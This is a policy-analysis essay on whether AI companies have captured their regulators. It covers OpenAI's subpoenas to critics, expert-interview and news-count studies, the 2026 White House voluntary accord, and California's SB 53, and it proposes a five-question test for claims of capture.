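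In 2025, OpenAI used the courts to pursue a similar suspicion, that Elon Musk was behind its other critics. Musk was suing the company over its plan to change from a nonprofit into a more conventional business. OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News. They included the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

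Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home in August, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators, among other things. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, so it was reasonable to ask who paid for its work. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, both said that Musk did not fund them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

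OpenAI had grounds for asking about money, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute millions of dollars in 2015 and Encode had chosen to take part in the case. Its reasons for demanding a campaigner's messages about a safety bill are much less clear, because the dispute was over OpenAI's corporate structure. Even a small nonprofit with nothing to hide has to spend time and pay legal fees to respond to a subpoena, which may discourage others from criticising the company.

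Some safety groups receive money from AI developers. Anthropic funds Public First Action, for example, so the group's arguments for stronger safeguards may reflect what Anthropic wants. Legislators should know about the funding before they meet the group's lobbyists, but they would still have to decide whether the safeguards are worth having.

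## The charge that AI companies keep regulation weak

Other critics think AI companies face too little regulation and have helped to keep it that way. They believe companies use access, expertise and money to stop binding rules, dilute them or replace them with promises. Carpenter and Moss would call this corrosive capture. In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, the AI Now Institute complains of a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" that portrays AI regulation as needless bureaucracy. It sees a complete reversal in US federal policy and a growing reluctance to regulate in the EU.

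### What 17 experts feared

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, about industry influence on US policy for general-purpose AI. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four people from European organisations. The team did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models.

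Wei and colleagues defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. The people they interviewed disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only one, preventing harm, came up in more than half of the interviews.

The experts agreed more about what could go wrong. Most worried that industry would obtain weak regulation or none at all. Their examples included an exemption for a particular company and a law that moved duties from model developers to the businesses using their models. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those three experts thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars. A former congressional staffer described a combination of the two, in which a large company asks for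 a law requiring what it already does, which costs it little and forces its competitors to catch up.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting regulation as a threat to innovation or to the race with China; offering voluntary policies as the model for a law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
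| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research and supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data while publicising beneficial uses |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to executives' technical knowledge or fame |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promises to fund sympathetic candidates |

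Some of the influence was subtle. The former staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where legislators are bound to lose, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of people at a conference, who were very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

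The experts disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. One mentioned that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Other experts did not think such moves were a major problem yet.

The counts in the table show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviewer also showed people a list of channels before asking which mattered most, and this probably produced more agreement than an open question would have. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and they interviewed no current employees of AI developers, so nobody gave the companies' side. But people who work on legislation see meetings and drafts that leave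 no public record, so their opinions are useful evidence about where to look.

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. The US had little regulation of these models to capture in early 2024, so the fear of weak rules was mostly a prediction. California's removal of outside audits from SB 53 the next year fits that prediction, but Illinois's audit law does not. The low ranking of donations is out of date because the AI super PACs did not exist then.

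### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure regulatory capture through news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, avoidance or violation of the law, and influence over public debate and knowledge. They searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. The two most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and avoidance or violation of the law.

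Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage, because people who share articles about corporate influence choose ones that contain it.

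Even the Reuters figures depend on how the team chose the articles. The team kept only reports whose titles contained certain words, including "antitrust" and the names of large technology companies. Such a search will find many stories about companies accused of breaking the law, which may partly explain why that category was so common.

The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on, but another team might well have reached a different count.

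A more serious problem is that the team counted conduct that may not be regulatory capture, such as ignoring copyright law. A company that does this has broken a rule, but it has not necessarily changed the rule or influenced the people who enforce it. The violation might be evidence of capture if officials declined to act because of industry pressure, but that would need separate proof. The list also includes complaining publicly that rules are unfair, exaggerating what AI can do, and governments repeating industry's arguments.

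The argument that regulation stifles innovation was the most common justification in the sample, appearing in 16% of articles. It is sometimes true, and an official may repeat it after weighing the evidence. Birhane and colleagues found at least one mechanism of capture in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. If "capture" applies to 85% of ordinary reports on AI policy, the term no longer distinguishes capture from normal politics.

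The study is more useful as a list of methods for investigators to check than as a measurement. Birhane and colleagues accept that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. It is therefore hard to use these data to justify their conclusion that policymakers should treat the influence of AI companies as an emergency.

### Safety work as an argument against law

Companies may also hold off regulation with work that is valuable in itself. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company avoids a law by designing its technology to fall outside the law's scope. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. Privacy laws mostly protect data that identifies a person, and Google said the encryption prevented either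 company from seeing such data.

Companies can also use safety testing to influence laws that do not exist yet. Large developers have published policies that promise stronger precautions once tests show a model has reached a certain level of ability, and they describe these tests as scientific and dependable. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies point out that the science of testing is still young. Anthropic told California's legislators in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The companies then pay for research to improve the tests, which makes their voluntary policies look more credible.

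Yew and Judge call this "regulatory backburning", after the firefighters' practice of burning a strip of land ahead of a wildfire to deprive it of fuel. They do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies run them in bad faith.

The companies' two statements are compatible because a test can be good enough to help a company decide what to do next but too uncertain for a court to base a fine on. The weakness of the tests is therefore a fair objection to a law that sets a pass mark, but a poor one to a law that makes companies publish their tests and report their failures, since this would help the science mature.

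Events in California only partly support Yew and Judge's argument. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, made it compulsory to publish and follow the kind of policy that had been voluntary. If the voluntary policies had worked like a backburn, they would have left nothing for a law to do. But each developer still decides what its policy requires, and the companies' own practices supplied most of the law's content.

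Yew and Judge also show how safety language can mislead officials. Anthropic developed a training method called Constitutional AI, in which AI models check outputs against written principles with little human involvement. Documents from the European Parliament's archives unit, which used the technology, stated that the method "ensures" that the AI follows those principles. No current training method can guarantee that, and an official who believes this claim may see less need for people to check the system.

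### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration has since centred its policy on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

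The companies that signed the accord promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories also agreed that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

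The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
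| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it plans, and by when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping its promises |

A company that misses a date faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site citing Semafor, the companies and the task force have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor. Auditors can't do much until those areas are defined.

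None of the accord's five deadlines concerns publishing what an auditor finds, whereas the Illinois law requires a published report and fines developers that skip the audit. Yew and Judge compare the outside testing of AI models to credit ratings on Wall Street, where banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. An auditor under the accord has the same reason, and if its report stays private, outsiders cannot judge whether it was too generous.

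Most leading developers' poor record on the Seoul commitments of 2024 is not encouraging either.

The accord's weakness does not by itself show regulatory capture. The timing looks suspicious, because the companies signed about six weeks after Mark Zuckerberg asked Trump to choose light-touch appointees for the planned FINRA-style regulator. But Trump already preferred light regulation, and several signatories had asked for more regulation than they got. Amodei, who had wanted a federal agency with the power to block dangerous models, said at the signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

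The accord has also not replaced any binding rule so far. The state laws are still in force or due to take effect on schedule, and members of Congress proposed stricter bills after the signing. The charge would be much stronger if companies began to cite the accord as a reason to reject those bills or override the state laws. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it asked California to treat a company's signature on the EU's voluntary code as compliance with state rules.

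### Who the government's testers answer to

Officials could check the companies' claims by testing models themselves, if the testers are free to report bad results. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The news raised concerns about the centre's independence.

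Political leaders had already influenced government testing. In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By May 2026 the administration was relying on the centre to review advanced models.

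Reporting to the White House is different from reporting to industry, and the president is entitled to supervise the executive branch. The informality is more troubling, because if conversations are unrecorded, it is hard to find out later why a test result changed. The White House also negotiates directly with the companies whose models the government tests. If the testers depend on one political office, a company needs to persuade only that office.

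Political control could just as easily hurt a company. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without a review by other agencies, and a White House that disliked a developer might press the testers for an unfavourable result. A company could exploit the reporting arrangement, but no evidence has emerged that anyone has changed a test result in either direction.

### The case for speed and flexibility

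Defenders of voluntary rules have a good argument that such rules can take effect sooner than laws. The accord gave companies three months to hire auditors. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, but the first audits it requires begin in 2028. Models improve a great deal in that time, so a modest check now may do more good than a thorough one later.

Voluntary rules are also easier to correct. If an auditor finds a test useless, the company can replace it the following week, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a statute. A fixed rule can quickly become outdated, as the compute threshold of 10^26 operations shows. Officials could use a trial period to learn which audits work before writing them into law, and Hassabis proposed starting his standards body with such a period.

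Some defenders also argue that passing laws quickly makes capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public from a new technology may expose people to the "subtler and more enduring danger of regulatory capture". Companies in a fast-moving field know far more than officials do, so a rushed law will probably rely on what the companies choose to share. Wei and colleagues partly agree. They think industry participation is inevitable and often useful, and that self-regulation can be beneficial.

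The argument about speed is a reason to start with voluntary measures, but not to stop there. A company can hire an auditor while Congress works on a law requiring audits. The argument about flexibility counts against detailed technical standards, but it has little force against a fine for breaking a promise, since the promise can change without any change to the fine.

Casper and colleagues argue that officials' ignorance is also a reason to require reports. Wei and colleagues recommend building more expertise inside government, funding research independently of industry and involving civil society before officials draft a proposal. Most of their experts doubted that publishing lists of lobbying meetings would achieve much by itself.

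### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accused the company of using its reputation for safety to gain money and power. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation" and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

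The signatories included people who rarely agree about AI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wants much stronger regulation. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf co-founded the open-model platform Hugging Face. The phrase "self-serving regulation" suits all of them because it could mean rules that are too strict or too weak. An advocate of open models can read it as a complaint about rules that shut out competitors. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin 2026) reports the opposite complaint from the Center for AI Safety, which alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

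Anthropic's record partly supports that allegation, because many of the changes it requested to SB 1047 would have weakened the bill. But it then cautiously backed the amended version, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, and later endorsed SB 53 and the Illinois audit law. A company that mainly wanted weak regulation could have kept quiet and let its trade associations object.

The complaint about weakened pledges concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more capable models. The Center for AI Safety objects that the company dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally in February 2026. This was not regulatory capture, because Anthropic changed its own policy and no regulator was involved. The change is more relevant to assessing the accord that Anthropic signed seven months later. In 2025, Anthropic had warned California's legislators that,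 without a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety work.

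## How to test a claim of regulatory capture

Critics have accused Anthropic both of backing strict rules to shut out rivals and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Either accusation could be true of one rule and false of another, so a useful test starts with one claim about one rule. Five questions make Carpenter and Moss's three conditions for diagnosing capture easier to apply to a bill or agency rule.

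| Question | Condition it tests | Evidence for the claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would a rule in the public interest contain? | Public interest | The actual rule falls short of a benchmark stated in advance | The rule meets the benchmark |
| Who bears the cost? | Shift in policy | Rivals pay enough to leave the market or stay out, or companies escape a duty that the benchmark includes | Rivals are exempt, or the companies still have the duty |
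| What did the company ask for? | Intent | Letters, amendments or drafts that request the harmful feature | Requests for the opposite |
| Did the rule change in that direction? | Shift in policy | Successive drafts move toward the request | The text stays the same or moves away |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Cause | Officials had planned something else until the company intervened | Officials had already chosen this outcome for their own reasons |

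A claim that fails any of these questions is false as stated, although a narrower version may be true. If evidence on a question is missing, the claim is unproven but not necessarily false.

A critic should set a benchmark before looking at who won, because it is always possible to choose one afterward that makes the winner look guilty. For reporting rules, a reasonable benchmark is that officials hear about serious incidents and dangerous abilities in time to act, that somebody independent checks what developers report, and that the rule costs no more than this requires. Someone who doubts that officials would use the information well may prefer no rule at all. They will judge almost any reporting law a failure, and should state that view before calling the law a product of capture.

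### Who bears the cost

Suppose a reporting rule costs every covered company $2 million a year and exempt companies nothing. That is 0.02% of revenue for a covered company with $10 billion in annual sales and 0.4% for one with $500 million.

The $2 million figure is invented and probably too high for reporting alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an estimate for its 2024 rule that works out to 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, or about $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. The table also shows ten times that amount, because the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the estimate was too low.

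| Annual revenue | Assumed cost of $2 million | BIS average, about $67,000 | Ten times the BIS average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.0007% | 0.007% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.013% | 0.13% |
| Exempt company | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The state laws will cost more than the BIS rule because they require more than reports. No official estimate of their cost per company is known.

In every column, the company with $500 million in revenue pays 20 times the share of its revenue that the larger one pays. In Hviid and Olczak's model, however, an established firm gains from a fixed cost only if a rival leaves the market or never enters it. People who call reporting rules a barrier to entry usually cite the difference in shares without showing that it would have either effect. A company that can afford to train a model like Grok 4, which cost an estimated $490 million, is unlikely to leave or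 stay out of the market because of another $2 million.

The claim would be plausible only if the cost were much higher. At $50 million a year, the rule would cost the smaller company 10% of its revenue and the larger one 0.5%. Paperwork alone is unlikely to cost that much, but a licensing delay might. If a company earns $500 million a year from a single product, a month's delay in launching it could cost about $42 million. A company with $10 billion in sales could lose the same share of its revenue, but if it has several models, it could keep selling the others while it waits.

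Exemptions create a different problem because costs jump at the threshold. A company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit would have to pay the $2 million when its revenue reached $500 million, and would need another $10 million in sales to make up for it. Until then, it would have earned more by staying just below the threshold.

A company that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in about ten days, so the jump would hardly affect a successful AI start-up. A slow-growing company might hesitate for longer. If the cost were $50 million, the range would extend to $750 million, and even a fast-growing company would notice. In California the jump is smaller than this example suggests, because smaller frontier developers already have some reporting duties.

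A company might also support a cheap rule hoping that legislators will make it expensive later. This suspicion is hard to refute because it concerns a future law, but a company with such a plan should resist permanent exemptions and want officials to be able to extend the rule without new legislation. It therefore matters who can change the threshold. In the Federal Register notice, BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow, but said that the commerce secretary would update the technical thresholds, which might limit the growth. In California, only the legislature can change who has the main duties, so a company that wanted to extend them to smaller rivals would have to ask for a new bill.

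### What the company asked for

A company's public support for "regulation" is weak evidence of which rule it wants. Letters to legislators are better evidence, and proposed amendments are better still, because a company has to choose exact words. The most informative documents are those a company did not expect to become public, such as OpenAI's 2022 white paper for European officials, which came to light only when a journalist obtained it. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private.

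An investigator can then compare the requests with what a company with each motive would ask for. A company trying to exclude rivals should oppose exemptions for small firms and ask for requirements that cost the same whatever a firm's size, preferably ones it already meets. A company trying to weaken a rule should ask for narrower definitions, longer deadlines, smaller penalties and less outside checking. Companies that think a rule is badly written will make some of these requests too, so a single request proves little. A request that contradicts the company's public reasons is stronger evidence. If a company says it supports incident reporting but asks for a definition that excludes nearly every incident, its stated support should count for less.

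Letters can mislead in other ways. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research on federal rulemaking in which organised interests tended to submit enormous comments that seemed intended for "packing the record" before a lawsuit. A company writing for a future judge may raise objections that it doesn't expect the agency to accept. It may also ask for more than it wants so that it has something to give up.

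### Whether comments change rules

Most of the evidence on this question comes from federal agencies, which usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then publish a final version. Researchers can compare the two texts, except in cases like the BIS rule, which was never finalized.

The best-known study, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules, while other commenters did not. The influence of business grew as its share of the comments increased. Earlier studies had found little sign that business had disproportionate influence.

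*Comments that Count* (2026) reports similar evidence from financial regulation, based on letters about corporate governance rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission was more likely to cite letters from publicly traded companies and to make material changes that agreed with them, especially when the companies wanted changes that favoured management.

However, an agency's citation of a comment is poor evidence by itself that the comment influenced the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited comments, they made no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments, including ones they have rejected, partly to defend themselves in court.

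Many of the changes agencies make are small. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, but much less often when the comment was about substance. They rarely changed a policy because someone had questioned its legal basis.

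Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings and 70,075 comments. They used AI to extract each specific duty from the proposed and final rules, matched comments to the duties they discussed, and checked samples of the AI's work by hand. The agency revised 69% of the duties that at least five commenters had discussed and 51.5% of the rest. But among duties in the same rulemaking, the difference could have been due to chance. Controversial rules may attract more comments and also need more revision.

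Support or opposition from commenters also made no clear difference to whether the agency revised a duty. It revised 62% of the duties with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter, a gap small enough to be chance. Organisations outnumbered individuals among commenters on 87% of the heavily discussed duties that the agency only reworded, but on only 57% of those it changed in substance. That seems to contradict the idea that organised interests get the important changes, but the study did not measure the influence of business. Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation had sent it, and their category includes charities as well as companies.

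Congressional attention may limit companies' influence over a rule. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups. The groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention to a rule, but presidential attention made no such difference. Congress has paid a lot of attention to frontier AI, so companies may find it harder to change a reporting rule through comments than to change an obscure technical standard.

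*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* is about AI itself, but it addresses a different question, which is who gives evidence to federal officials. Tran and colleagues selected 40 proposed rules and requests for information that were closely related to AI, from ten agencies. They cut 13,698 comments to 2,664 by removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, then used AI models to extract and classify the sources that each comment cited.

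In comments of equal length, governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to their associations. Anyone who reads only a company's own letter may therefore miss the most detailed version of its case.

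Commenters of all kinds cited themselves. Thirty-eight organisations, 5% of those counted, made 55% of the self-citations. They included businesses, universities, civil society groups and trade associations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through superior information, but their method is not well suited to testing this. Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture is about the sheer volume of technical material, whereas Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length and left out attached reports. A company can also describe private tests of its own model without citing anything, and officials may have no way to check them. The study does refute the simpler claim that companies write the best-documented comments.

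Tran and colleagues say they could not test whether any of these comments changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to regulation. The evidence that business comments influence rules therefore comes from agency rulemaking on other subjects, such as pollution and corporate governance. It does not show how much a letter to a California senator or a conversation with the president matters.

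### What would have happened otherwise

A company may get what it asked for without having influenced anyone. In Fan and Yao's sample, the agency revised about half of the duties that attracted few or no comments. A company that asked for changes to ten such duties could have expected about five to change even if the agency had never read its letter, though not necessarily in the direction it wanted. Most of the duties the agency revised had not been discussed by any commenter.

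Officials may also have reached the same view independently, or heard it from someone with no money at stake. Companies can predict what officials will accept, and a lobbyist who asks mainly for changes that are already likely will have a high success rate.

Comparisons between rules are hard to interpret because lobbyists choose their targets. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews major federal rules before they are published, and outsiders can ask for meetings about them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that rules discussed at such meetings were 29% more likely to change. But companies ask for meetings about contentious rules, and the White House might have changed those anyway.

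Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review, using a statistical model designed for non-random samples. Lobbying was still associated with changes to the rules. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison, although the model can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured or assumed.

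A company may have had influence even if the text did not change. Officials may have spoken to its lobbyists before writing the first draft, in which case the proposal already contains what the company wanted. Officials may also have abandoned an unpublished plan.

Four kinds of evidence can help test a claim of capture about a single law. An official body may admit the reason for a change, as a California committee did over SB 53. The change may come soon after a request and use the same unusual wording. Only one company may have wanted it. Or a similar legislature that faced less lobbying may have made a different choice. None of these is conclusive, but a claim supported by several is much stronger than one that relies on a company being pleased with the result.

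### Did Anthropic back SB 53 to shut out rivals?

David Sacks's October 2025 accusation concerned state regulation in general. Its most specific version is that Anthropic supported California's SB 53 to burden smaller competitors.

SB 53 partly meets the benchmark. Officials receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks, but no independent party has to check them, and the definition of an incident leaves out some early warnings. These gaps weaken the law, but they don't support Sacks's charge, which depends on the law demanding too much of small companies.

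The compliance costs don't fit the charge of regulatory capture either. Small start-ups are exempt from the main duties, and Google, Meta and OpenAI will not leave the market over the cost of publishing a safety framework. The companies most at risk are those just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and even on a high estimate of $2 million a year, they would pay 0.4% of their revenue to comply.

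Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller firms in its letter of support, and no known document shows the company asking California to cover them. The objections to exempting companies by size came from trade associations.

Legislators moved the bill away from what a company trying to exclude start-ups would want when they raised the revenue threshold. Anthropic's support may have helped the bill pass, but others began the push for it.

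The claim therefore fails as stated, mainly because of who pays to comply. The narrower claim that Anthropic wanted its large competitors to have to do what it was already doing holds up, though whether that was its main reason is unknown. Even a purely selfish motive would not make the law an example of capture, because holding the largest developers to published safety plans brings the law closer to the benchmark.

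### Did industry opposition produce the voluntary accord?

The second claim is that the United States got voluntary promises in the White House accord of September 2026 because the industry had resisted binding federal rules.

The accord falls short of the benchmark. It provides for outside auditors but does not require companies to report incidents to the government. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) describes a one-page document that states no consequences for a company that ignores it. State and federal draft laws also include internal controls and outside audits, so the accord differs from them more in enforcement than in what it asks of companies.

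The companies bear little extra cost. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The companies also avoid penalties, and each chooses its own auditor.

The evidence on what the industry asked for is unusually direct. Accounts differ on who drafted the accord, but in each of them regulated companies wrote the terms of their own oversight. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who says he began thinking about it at that dinner, the week before the signing. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports Zuckerberg giving more credit to his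 fellow executives, saying that the company leaders had drafted a list of principles.

But not all the signatories had opposed binding rules, and the accord was weaker than what Anthropic and Google executives had proposed. According to Stan, Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting and did not sign, so even the voluntary version lacked the whole industry's support. The claim fits Meta much better than it fits the industry as a whole.

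It is harder to say what Trump would have done without Zuckerberg. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology and promised that the government would not support calls for guardrails. He had favoured light regulation long before the dinner and might well have chosen voluntary promises anyway.

On the other hand, binding rules were conceivable, since the White House had been reviewing a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA since July, and the Commerce Department had been willing to restrict Anthropic's models in June. The claim would be close to proved if officials had prepared a compulsory scheme and dropped it after Zuckerberg's call in August or the dinner in September, but no published account shows that they did.

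The evidence supports the part of the claim that industry leaders, and Zuckerberg in particular, shaped the accord and left out penalties. It has not been proven that they prevented a binding rule that would otherwise have existed. The claim about the accord comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's conditions than the claim about SB 53 does, because the accord departs from the benchmark in a way that would benefit the accused companies, and at least one of them worked for that result.

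The table lists the records that could change either judgement.

| Claim | Missing evidence | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SB 53 | Anthropic's private messages to Senator Wiener and the governor's office | Requests to cover smaller developers | Requests to keep or widen the exemption |
| Anthropic and SB 53 | Compliance costs of companies just above $500 million in revenue | A company sells itself or stops training models because of the cost | Costs close to the BIS estimate |
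| The accord | White House drafts from July to September 2026 | A binding plan that officials dropped after companies objected | No binding plan in any draft |
| The accord | Zuckerberg's draft and the changes made to it | Executives removed penalties that officials had proposed | Officials asked for voluntary terms from the start |

### Safeguards against both kinds of capture

Researchers have proposed many safeguards, but no known study has measured whether any of them reduces capture of AI policy. Evidence from other fields is mixed, and some of it suggests that a safeguard can give companies another opportunity to lobby.

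The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed supported public consultation because individuals and civil society groups can take part. Yet Yackee and Yackee found that commenters from outside business did not influence final rules. Having more commenters does not seem to help much. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, found that the Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged mass campaigns, in which many people send it similar comments, but did not respond to them in substance.

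Small groups may do better by joining with others unlike themselves. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, interviewed by the Niskanen Center, finds that agencies are especially likely to change rules after comments from coalitions of diverse organisations. A labour union, a child-safety charity and a group of AI researchers might therefore achieve more with one detailed letter than with three separate ones. But such coalitions may choose causes that are easier to win, which could explain some of their success.

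Wei and colleagues also mention independent review of new rules. This can go wrong if the reviewers meet mostly with companies, as has happened in White House review. The Center for Progressive Reform found that 65% of the participants in White House reviewers' meetings with outsiders represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. A reviewer who has to meet both sides, or who publishes reasons for every change, would be harder to capture, though this too is untested for AI.

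Another proposal is a public advocate, an official who argues for people who cannot afford lobbyists. This would address the imbalance more directly than an open comment period, but it would cost money and slow decisions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that wider participation takes time, and in a field that changes this quickly, delay can favour companies that want no rule.

Governments can rely less on companies' expertise by paying for their own. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that some government positions have no public funding and need outside money. Better salaries would help fill these positions and make a later job in industry less tempting. Stricter limits on moving to industry would also reduce conflicts of interest, but might discourage the specialists governments most need. The same expert thought that government ethics offices often know too little about AI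 companies to recognise a conflict. Many of the interviewees saw no practical remedy for cultural capture.

Preventing entry-barrier capture requires different measures, most obviously exemptions for small companies. Legislators could also phase in the duties between, say, $500 million and $1 billion in revenue so that costs rise more gradually. Federal law already makes agencies consider how a new rule would affect small businesses, but its definition of "small" excludes the companies that matter here. In the Federal Register notice, BIS certified that its rule would not significantly affect small businesses, which it described as having at most $47 million in revenue and 1,500 employees. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a model that could compete with OpenAI's would not have counted.

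Reporting rules are themselves a safeguard against corrosive capture because they make officials less dependent on what lobbyists choose to tell them. Wei and colleagues recommend them partly for this reason. The protection is weaker without independent audits to check the reports.

The simplest improvement would be to publish the changes that companies request, which federal lobbying reports leave out. Disclosure alone may not limit industry influence much, but it would let outsiders answer two of the five questions: what a company asked for, and whether the text then changed in that direction. California publishes its successive drafts and staff summaries of supporters' and opponents' arguments. The White House published the accord on the day the companies signed it, but not the drafts.
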